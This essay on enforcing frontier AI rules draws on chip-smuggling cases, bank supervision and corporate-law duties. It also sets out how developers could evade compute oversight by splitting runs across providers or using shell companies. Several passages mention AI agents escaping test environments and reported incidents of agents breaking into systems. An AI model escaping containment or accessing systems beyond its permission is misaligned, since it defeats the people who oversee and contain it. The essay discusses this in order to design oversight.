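A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties do not require proof of willfulness and can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government can also take away a violator's right to export.

A fine tied to the value of the goods can deter even large deals. If a smuggler's profit is a fifth of a shipment's value and the fine is twice that value, the expected fine exceeds the profit once the chance of punishment passes 10 percent. But many smugglers work through small companies that could never pay such a fine, so deterring them depends mostly on the threat of prison.

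In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department said they had used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, and had received more than $50 million from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. In the same investigation, prosecutors charged the chief executive of a Virginia technology services company and the owner of a New York technology company. Workers had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

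In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never sold any real estate. About 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips allegedly reached China before agents disrupted two more shipments. One of the four ran an Alabama electronics company that prosecutors said supplied the chips.

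The defendants in these two cases were mostly owners or managers of small intermediaries. In March 2026, however, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior executive of Super Micro Computer, one of the largest makers of AI servers. They also charged a manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors alleged that the three had sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that secretly passed many of them on to China. That company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors said that at least $510 million worth had gone to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The indictment did not charge Super Micro itself.

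The New York indictment also alleges that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. Inspectors trying to verify computing power can't detect this if they only count boxes. It would be safer to switch the machines on and compare their serial numbers and power use with the sales records.

None of the three cases charged an executive at Nvidia or at the Chinese companies that wanted the chips. American courts can do little to a buyer who stays in China. Prosecutors could reach Nvidia's executives but would have to show what those executives knew. Jensen Huang conceded under oath on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer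 it expected to divert them. Export law treats deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but a customer's smuggling does not prove that the seller avoided the truth.

These prosecutions show that the government can punish individuals for moving AI chips illegally. They would not help much against an American developer that buys its chips lawfully and then hides a training run. To imprison anyone for that, prosecutors would need either a false statement to a federal agency or a law that makes the concealment a crime.

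### Ways around the provider

Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, so no outside provider can cut off their computing power. Heim and colleagues would give such companies the same duties as an outside provider, so they couldn't avoid the rules by calling their computing internal. But each company would then be reporting on itself. The government could check those reports with inspections and a registry of who owns advanced chips, but it would still have to order the developer directly to stop a training run.

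A developer that rents its chips could split a training run among providers. For example, it could train on 100,000 H100s for about ten days at one company, then move the partly trained model to a second and then a third. Each provider would bill it for about 23 million chip-hours, too few for a run of 10^26 operations even at theoretical peak speed, but the three parts together would reach that total. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer using 100,000 chips at once would attract attention on the first day. Providers could also share information about their largest customers, but they would have to avoid exposing business secrets.

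Shell companies are a harder problem because they can make the identity check itself unreliable. When a provider asks who owns a customer, a dishonest customer can give a false name or name a real person who is only a front. Heim and colleagues suggest the enhanced checks that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report. Such checks are affordable when a customer wants to spend $310 million on a training run, but would be excessive for a customer renting eight chips. The November rule's threshold of 750 chips seems a reasonable place to start, since renting that many for a year costs about $30 million at Nebius's October price.

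Foreign cloud providers can ignore an American regulator unless they need something from the United States, and at present most of them need Nvidia's chips. Heim and colleagues describe a "club" of countries that would supply advanced chips only to places that supervise their cloud providers, and the November rule applies similar pressure to individual data centers. This pressure works only while American technology is clearly better. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its Chinese competitor, a protected market in which to improve its chips. If Huawei catches up, developers could avoid American oversight by renting from data centers that use no American technology.

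The last difficulty is that providers often profit from the developers they would police. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. Even a provider with no stake in a developer loses revenue by cutting it off.

Investors do not always protect the developers they fund. Amazon warned the government about the bypass that led to the June order against Anthropic. But passing on a warning is easier than cutting off a major customer. A regulator that wants a provider to act against its own interests should therefore leave it little discretion. The order should name the account, the restriction and the deadline, and set a penalty larger than the revenue the provider would lose by complying.

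## Bank supervision: growth caps, removal of managers and personal accountability

American bank regulators already have most of the powers that the bills in Congress would create for AI, and they have used them for decades. They can freeze a bank's growth, order it to stop a practice, fine it by the day and ban its managers from the industry. British regulators also know in advance which executive is responsible for each part of a bank, so they can more easily hold someone to account when that part fails.

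### What American bank regulators can order

The American powers come from section 1818 of title 12 of the U.S. Code. Three agencies share them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) licenses national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks. A regulator can act against a bank or an individual manager for breaking a law or a written agreement with the regulator, or for engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice". It can also act if it has reasonable cause to believe one of these is about to happen.

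To issue a cease order, the regulator first serves a notice of charges and holds a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. If it proves the charges, it can order the bank to stop the practice and repair the damage. It can make the bank repay customers, sell assets, stop growing, or hire qualified managers the regulator approves.

A temporary order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. To issue one, the regulator must find that waiting for the hearing would probably cause insolvency, drain the bank's assets or earnings, weaken the bank or hurt its depositors. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to wait up to 45 days before a court could hear most objections. Congress gave banks this early access to a judge in 1966, and regulators still have a usable emergency power. That weakens the case for keeping judges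 away from AI orders, although judges know more about bank finances than about AI models.

Regulators can also issue a temporary order when a bank's records are too incomplete or inaccurate for them to determine its financial condition. The bank must then correct the records or stop whatever made them unreliable. An AI law could copy this almost word for word, requiring a developer with inconsistent compute records to pause its training run until it corrected them. Officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

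The daily fines have three tiers, which apply to managers as well as banks:

- up to $5,000 for breaking a law, an order or a written agreement;
- up to $25,000 if the violation is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings a profit, or if a reckless unsafe practice does so;
- up to $1 million for knowing misconduct that causes a substantial loss or gain.

Congress requires the agencies to raise these amounts for inflation. The White House budget office skipped the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left a gap in the price data, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A penalty of $1 million a day would quickly ruin most executives, though OpenAI could easily pay it.

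To ban a manager from banking, the regulator must show misconduct, either a harmful result or personal gain, and either dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. It can suspend the manager while the case is pending. A ban covers every insured bank and credit union, and knowingly violating it is a crime. Even if a manager resigns, the regulator has six years from the departure to start a case.

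### Why banks usually comply

Teams of government examiners work with large banks all year. They routinely read internal reports and question staff, so a request for documents is not an accusation. If a bank refuses, the regulator can issue a subpoena, and willfully ignoring it is a crime.

A bank also needs things that only the government can give it, such as deposit insurance. The FDIC can end that insurance after a hearing, and the OCC must then put a national bank into receivership, where an outsider takes it over. Regulators rarely go that far, but a bank that depends on their approval has good reason to settle. If the FDIC recommends a measure and the bank's main regulator does not take it or offer an acceptable plan within 60 days, the statute also lets the FDIC take the measure itself under certain conditions. The Commerce Department's long delay over Megaspeed shows why such a backup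 might be useful.

Congress never defined an "unsafe or unsound practice". Courts have often relied on a 1966 explanation by John Horne, a senior regulator, who described it as conduct contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could lead to abnormal risk or loss (Federal Register, 2026). Leaving the term open lets officials deal with dangers that legislators did not foresee, but also gives them a great deal of discretion.

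The OCC and the FDIC have limited that discretion. Under a rule in force since November 2, 2026, a practice is unsafe only if it has materially harmed a bank's finances or is likely to do so, or is likely to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that a merely possible harm is not enough. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Critics objected that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that examiners can still comment on weak procedures, and the rule does not affect cases based on a violation of law.

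For AI, the 1966 wording would work better than the new rule. Most people would want a regulator to act on a 2 percent chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic, even though such harm is not "likely". The other half of Horne's test would be harder to apply to AI, because its standard is prudent operation. Bankers and their supervisors have had more than a century to work out what that means, while AI developers are still learning how to keep a model inside a test environment.

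### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch employees sales goals that the OCC later called unreasonable. To meet them, employees opened accounts in customers' names without permission. The bank paid a $185 million fine in September 2016 over practices that produced as many as 2 million phony accounts, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*. Lawyers for former executives dispute how regulators made such estimates. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* treats it as verified that the bank fired 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years.

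The OCC had been examining the bank throughout. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that early in 2010, OCC examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch business, about the 700 whistleblower complaints that workers were gaming the sales goals. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that examiners had focused on the bank's processes rather than on what those processes were reporting, and had drawn conclusions without finding the cause of the complaints. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021) reached a similar conclusion. Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch business's former risk officer, told American Banker that the OCC paid little attention until the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015, following newspaper stories.

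An AI auditor could easily make the same mistake. Under the Illinois act, the question is whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so an auditor could confirm that the company held every required meeting without asking why its models kept escaping from tests.

### The cap on growth

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in total assets it held at the end of 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans, and it would replace four directors within the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

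The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) based the cap on a number that Wells Fargo already reported every quarter. The average of that number over the current and previous quarters could not exceed its level at the end of 2017. To get the cap lifted, the bank had to write acceptable plans for better oversight and risk management, carry them out, and pass a review by outside experts whom the Federal Reserve had approved. The bank consented to the order and waived its rights to a hearing and an appeal.

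The order set a deadline of September 30, 2018, for the first outside review. The Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 3, 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, the board and "strict supervision", according to *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (Reg Report, 2025). The rest of the order ended in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), when Wells Fargo had about $2.1 trillion in assets (Wells Fargo, 2026).

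A cap like this can cost far more than a fine. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year, it would have had about $480 billion more in assets by June 2025. If it earned 1 percent a year on them, the cap would have been costing it $4.8 billion a year by then. By comparison, the bank made a single payment of $3 billion in 2020 to settle with the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

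Even so, the bank took more than seven years to satisfy the Federal Reserve, perhaps because its problems were very hard to fix or because a profitable bank could tolerate not growing. But the cap kept pressure on the bank throughout, without officials having to prove a new violation each year.

### Freezing a developer's compute

A regulator could cap an AI developer's growth in much the same way. After a serious breach, it could bar the developer from raising its quarterly training compute above the previous level until it had repaired its safety controls. Customers would keep their existing models, unlike Anthropic's customers in June 2026, and the cap would harm the company more as its competitors expanded. Such a cap differs from proposals to cap training compute for everyone, which aim to limit how capable models become.

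The comparison with banks is weakest on measurement. Outside accountants audit a bank's assets, most of which are loans or securities whose counterparties have matching records. No other party has records that match a developer's compute figures unless the developer rents its chips from a cloud provider.

The Federal Reserve's two-quarter average would also work poorly for compute, because a developer could leave its chips idle for three months and then use twice its usual amount on a single training run. A cap on compute would therefore need to limit each run as well as the total.

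American consumer prices rose by about 30 percent while Wells Fargo's cap was in force, so the cap, which was fixed in dollars, became tighter every year. A cap fixed in FLOP would instead loosen as algorithms improve. If they improve by 400 percent a year, as Ball estimates, a developer frozen at 10^26 FLOP could after one year train a model that would originally have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and after two years one that would have taken 25 × 10^26. Over seven years, the cap would barely limit what the developer could train unless officials kept lowering it.

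A growth cap would also do nothing about a dangerous model that already existed. It suits a company with persistently bad practices, but in an emergency the regulator would need a cease order.

### What happened to the executives

The OCC also pursued 11 former Wells Fargo executives. John Stumpf, the chief executive, accepted a $17.5 million fine and an industry ban in January 2020 (Los Angeles Times, 2020). He had already forfeited or returned about $70 million in pay, four times the fine (Reg Report, 2020). Tolstedt faced a penalty of up to $25 million and settled in March 2023 for $17 million and a ban (OCC, 2023).

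Three executives whose cases went to a hearing did much better. After years of proceedings before an in-house judge, the OCC ordered them to pay a total of $18.5 million. They appealed, and in 2025 the agency settled all three cases for $150,000, less than 1 percent of what it had ordered.

| Executive | What the OCC sought or ordered | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | Settled at the outset | $17.5 million and a ban |
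| Carrie Tolstedt, head of branch banking | Up to $25 million | $17 million and a ban |
| James Strother, general counsel | Settled | $3.5 million |
| Michael Loughlin, chief risk officer | Settled | $1.25 million |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer for branch banking | $10 million and a ban | No fine; ban lifted |
| Two audit executives | $8.5 million in total | $150,000 in total |

The OCC says its cases were fully supported and that it collected more than $43 million. Russ Anderson's lawyers say the in-house process was unfair and that the agency backed down when it faced a real court. Christopher McNeil, the retired judge who heard the cases, told American Banker the OCC may have expected to lose on appeal. The bank's insurance paid for the three executives' defense, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars. An executive with that kind of funding can keep litigating until the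 administration changes, so a regulator should probably not count on collecting fines from people who contest them.

Only Tolstedt faced criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, which carries up to five years in prison. In 2015 she had helped prepare a memo for the OCC that left out how many employees the bank had fired or lost during investigations of sales misconduct, according to Banking Dive. The judge gave her three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, and said that prosecutors had singled her out (American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal*).

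The memo was easier to prosecute than the false accounts would have been, because prosecutors had to show only that Tolstedt had misled the examiners, not that she had ordered anyone to open a false account. A law that placed examiners inside AI companies could also make it a crime to mislead them, which would give executives a personal reason to answer questions honestly.

### Named managers in Britain

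After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, who could often say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them about the problem. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, was designed to remove these defenses. A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior post. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing who is in charge of what. The bank itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

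Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules, as Norton Rose Fulbright explains. A manager who took sensible precautions is not liable if something still goes wrong, so this is not strict liability. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they took such steps but dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator must prove that they did not.

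It is also a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to make a decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors must show that the manager knew of the risk and behaved far worse than anyone could reasonably expect. They brought no cases in the first nine years after the offense was created. Few banks fail, and proving that one person's decision caused a failure is hard.

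### The TSB computer failure

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. Online, mobile and telephone banking broke down, as did systems in all 550 branches. The failure affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to fix everything. The bank paid £32.7 million in compensation (Financial Planning Today, *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*) and a £48.65 million fine (Bank of England).

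Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for the move and for supervising SABIS, the sister company that built and ran the new system. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) faults him for not having TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job after earlier, smaller transfers to the new system went badly. Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter, which the board never saw, saying that it was confident the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on assurances from other suppliers that contained caveats. The notice also faults Abarca for not checking whether SABIS had examined those assurances critically before he told colleagues that TSB could rely on the letter.

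The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, did not find Abarca dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at 15 percent of a year's income of £777,357, or £116,600, then cut it by 30 percent because he settled. He paid £81,620, about 38 days' income, five years after the failure.

An American regulator could not have banned him on those findings, because a ban there requires dishonesty or willful or continuing disregard. The British rule also covers ordinary carelessness by a person in charge, which is probably a more common cause of accidents than malice. If an AI company's safety chief accepted a contractor's letter saying that a test environment was secure, and a model then escaped from it, a regulator could similarly ask what the safety chief had done to check.

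The small fine is a weakness. At a 20 percent chance of punishment, Abarca's expected cost would have been about £16,000, roughly a week's income. An executive who expects a large bonus for launching on time might accept that. Losing their reputation may matter more to executives. An AI law could also make them return pay, as Stumpf did.

### Whether personal accountability changes behavior

When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behavior. This is weak evidence, because firms have little reason to tell their own supervisor that its rules don't work. Fines on senior managers have been too rare to provide much evidence about deterrence. The best-known case before Abarca's was that of Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

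Better evidence on risk-taking comes from 19th-century New England. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers who could lose their own money if their banks failed. New laws protected the property of women who married after a certain date, so bankers who married later had less of their household's wealth at stake. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The finding supports personal liability, though these bankers risked their family's fortune rather than a fine of five weeks' pay.

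Evidence on recruitment is thinner. Banks complain that waiting for approval makes it harder to hire senior people, especially from abroad, and the British government agrees. In July 2025 it proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms, cut the time limit for approvals from three months to two, and take the certification rules out of statute so that regulators could design lighter ones. It did not propose to drop named responsibilities or the duty to take reasonable steps. These add little work, since a bank has to decide who is in charge of what anyway.

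### What an AI regulator could borrow

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) considers applying two parts of this system to AI, licenses for frontier models and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers. A license would give officials something to withhold, as deposit insurance does. But it would also let them block a company before it had done anything wrong.

Even if AI developers needed a license, their regulator would lack a good measure of soundness. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital, roughly what it would have left after paying its debts, with the losses it might suffer. The ratio is imperfect, but it gives supervisors and banks a number to argue about. AI regulators have no similar number for how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. Compute indicates how large a model's training was, much as total assets indicate a bank's size, and a large bank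 can be sound.

American courts may also be less willing to let a new regulator impose fines than an established one. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. Two appeals courts have since let bank regulators continue to impose fines under section 1818, partly because of the long history of bank regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). An AI regulator would have no such history, so courts could block the fines that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security impose on companies after a hearing.

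Congress could reduce the risk by writing detailed technical duties, because one appeals court has allowed in-house fines under precise rules for shipping hazardous materials by air. Another has rejected such fines for unauthorized vaping products, comparing the violation to the old offense of selling bad food or wine, and a court might make the same comparison for a dangerous AI model. It would be safer to make the government prove its case to a jury before it collects a fine, which the Supreme Court accepted in 2026. That would be slower, but the Wells Fargo cases took years even without a jury.

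Experienced staff would be the hardest part of bank supervision to copy. American bank regulators employ thousands of people and can train new examiners alongside experienced ones, whereas the EU's AI Office has a small unit for the riskiest models. But there are thousands of American banks and only about five AI developers large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Ten resident examiners at each developer would make a team of about 50, which a government could afford even at high salaries. The government would have to rotate them between companies to keep them from growing too close to the people they examine.

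The British list of responsibilities is the easiest part of bank supervision to adopt, because it requires neither a license nor a measure of soundness. A law could make each frontier developer name one executive responsible for its compute reports, one for the security of its model weights and one for containing models during tests. The list would take almost no effort to write, and investigators would know whom to question first after an accident.

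## Company law and criminal law on the duties of executives

No agency can ban an American AI executive from the industry the way bank regulators can ban a banker. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) notes that officers and directors normally aren't liable for their company's violations unless they took part in them or completely neglected to supervise. Four bodies of law go further, at least for some companies: Delaware's duty of oversight, the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. They differ most in what an executive must have known to be liable.

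### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Almost all the leading frontier developers are Delaware corporations, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, so Delaware courts define what their directors owe the company. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The court said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious legal problems.

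In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court settled the test. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless. The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

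Such claims rarely succeeded until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream had sickened many people and killed three, according to Atkins and Lockwood's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Managers had seen positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The directors pointed out that government inspectors visited the plants. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that complying with regulations did not show that the board itself monitored food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). In its opinion, the court found it reasonable to infer that the board had no system at all for monitoring safety, and it let the suit continue. The parties settled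 for $60 million.

Two years later, Judge Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing, two of whose 737 MAX planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports and did not act after the first crash, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, without admitting wrongdoing.

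In January 2023 a Delaware court held for the first time that officers, the executives who run a company from day to day, owe this duty too (Covington, *For the First Time, a Delaware Court Holds That Corporate Officers Have*, 2023). The defendant was McDonald's former head of human resources, accused of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Under the ruling, an officer must set up reporting within his own area and pass serious warnings upward. The suit failed weeks later. The court also dismissed the claims against the directors, which left the board free to decide whether McDonald's should sue its former officer (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023).

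Courts have since allowed some claims under this duty to proceed. In January 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had ignored credible reports of sexual assault, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). But trials are very rare. An $8 billion claim over privacy violations at Meta went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to reach trial, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The defendants settled on the second day and later agreed to pay $190 million, about 2 percent of the claim.

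### A board that never hears about incidents

Suppose a large developer covered by California's SB 53 tests its models' hacking skills, and its agents escape from the tests five times in a year. Engineers log every escape and tell the head of research. The directors hear about revenue and data centers, but they have no safety committee, and nobody has ever been told to send them incident reports.

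Shareholders would have a fairly strong claim. They would argue that containing models is as central to an AI developer's business as food safety is to an ice cream maker's. They would not have to show that the directors knew about any particular escape, because a court can infer bad faith from the lack of any system for monitoring containment. Sending California the quarterly risk summaries that SB 53 requires would not protect the board, just as government inspections did not protect Blue Bell's. The head of research could also be liable under the McDonald's ruling for not passing the reports upward.

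The directors' best defense is that no court has treated AI safety as this central to a company. Stanford's analysis notes that *Marchand* involved an immediate physical danger and long-established regulation. The directors might also argue that they could not have foreseen the problem, but that has been hard to believe since July 2026, because a director who followed the news would know that agents escape. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs list incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts.

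The Stanford analysis is more cautious about a board whose lawyers never told it about SB 53. It argues that this is a governance problem, and that it becomes a bad-faith problem only if the board hears the advice and ignores it. This seems right if the directors received safety reports that left out one subject, but it is hard to reconcile with *Marchand* if they received no safety reports at all.

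### A board that hears and does nothing

Suppose the same developer has a safety committee that receives a quarterly report on the escapes. In the third report, the head of safety asks the directors to suspend the tests until engineers rebuild the test environment. The minutes record that the committee received the report and moved on to the next item.

Here shareholders would argue that the directors ignored red flags. That test is demanding. In August 2026 Judge Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed a second suit against Boeing, over a door plug that blew out of a plane above Portland, Oregon, because workers had not put back its bolts. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), a warning must create a need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The shareholders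 had filed 95 pages of allegations drawn from routine reports and presentations to the board. In Zurn's view, these showed that the board paid attention to safety and was told what managers were doing about the risks (Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* (2026)).

The AI developer's directors would be in a worse position than Boeing's, because they had a specific warning, repeated events and a request they never answered. The claim against them would probably survive a motion to dismiss. If they had instead discussed the request and chosen a cheaper repair that failed, they would probably win, because courts leave such choices to directors even when the choices turn out badly.

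Directors don't have that freedom when the law requires a specific action. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its safety framework. If the framework calls for suspending tests after an escape, directors who knowingly let the tests continue are allowing the company to break the law, not just weighing a business risk. Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach government agencies, lost their oversight suit partly because they could not point to a law of this kind that the company had broken. A state law with small fines can therefore support a much larger claim against directors, though the risk of such a claim also gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

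A board can most easily protect its directors from liability by creating a committee, reading the committee's reports and recording the reasons for its own decisions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Such a committee might prevent accidents, but one that only recorded every warning and ordered minor repairs would protect directors almost as well.

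Even a successful shareholder suit recovers only what the company lost. If escaped agents cause $5 billion of damage to strangers who cannot make the developer pay, its shareholders have little to recover.

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In November, shareholders brought an oversight claim against Alphabet's directors in federal court in California. They allege the board ignored signs that Google was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). The case could show how judges treat an AI company's board, but it concerns copyright and biometric data, not catastrophic risk.

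### Convictions without proof of knowledge

Under American food and drug law, an executive can go to prison for a violation even if prosecutors cannot prove he knew about it. The Supreme Court established this in 1943 in the case of Joseph Dotterweich, the head of a small company that had shipped adulterated and mislabeled drugs. The Court upheld his conviction although the jury had failed to convict the company.

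The court explained the test in 1975, in a case against John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted, but prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had not done so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park, who was fined $250, could not show this, partly because inspectors had warned him about similar conditions in Philadelphia.

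Jack and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have sickened 56,000 people. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanors, and prosecutors accepted that they had no evidence either man knew the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the prison terms in 2016 by two votes to one. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent, so it remains unsettled whether a court can imprison an executive who was not negligent.

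The case of Paul Kruse, Blue Bell's former president, shows why prosecutors like this doctrine. They first charged him with felonies for allegedly concealing the listeria problem, but the jury could not agree on a verdict. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor that required no proof of intent and paid $100,000.

Critics object that prison is for people who have done something blameworthy. Defenders reply that a company's president can inspect its warehouse while consumers can't, and that the doctrine removes any advantage an executive might gain from not knowing. The Delaware duty is less effective at removing that advantage, because a director who has a committee in place and receives few reports is hard to accuse of bad faith.

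The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois create no such offense, and the prison terms in the FRONTIER Act would require proof that someone acted willfully. A legislature could adopt the doctrine, but strict liability would be fairer for missing or false reports than for what a model does. Any chief executive can make sure that the company reports a training run above 10^26 FLOP. But nobody can yet guarantee that a capable model will stay inside its test environment, whereas food companies know how to keep rats out of a warehouse. The defense of powerlessness would therefore either excuse nearly everyone or require courts to second-guess difficult engineering decisions.

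### Signing for the accounts

After accounting frauds destroyed Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped executives from excusing themselves by saying they had not read the accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files reports with the SEC must sign each quarterly and annual report and certify that they know of no material falsehood in it, that it fairly presents the company's finances, and that they have evaluated the controls that bring important information to them. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the Act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is willful, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

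The first chief executive tried under this provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty in the case, and several testified against him. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him. One of the five, Weston Smith, had admitted to certifying false accounts and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Prosecutors must prove that an executive knew the statement he signed was false, so a signature alone is not enough to convict him. Civil cases require less proof, and in 2009 a judge ordered Scrushy to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

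The Act also has a milder tool that avoids this problem. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can recover the bonuses and stock profits that the chief executive and chief financial officer received in the 12 months after the false report. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the SEC does not have to show that either executive took part in the misconduct.

An AI law could require a similar signature on a developer's total training compute, its list of safety incidents and its compliance with its own framework. A chief executive who risked prison would probably demand signed statements from the people below him, and they from their own staff, creating a written record of who vouched for what. The law could also let the regulator recover bonuses on the same terms.

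### Managers who answer for information requests

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers social networks, search engines and some chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company fails to comply, the manager commits a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Managers can also be guilty if the company gives false answers or destroys the information. The most serious of these offenses carry up to two years in prison.

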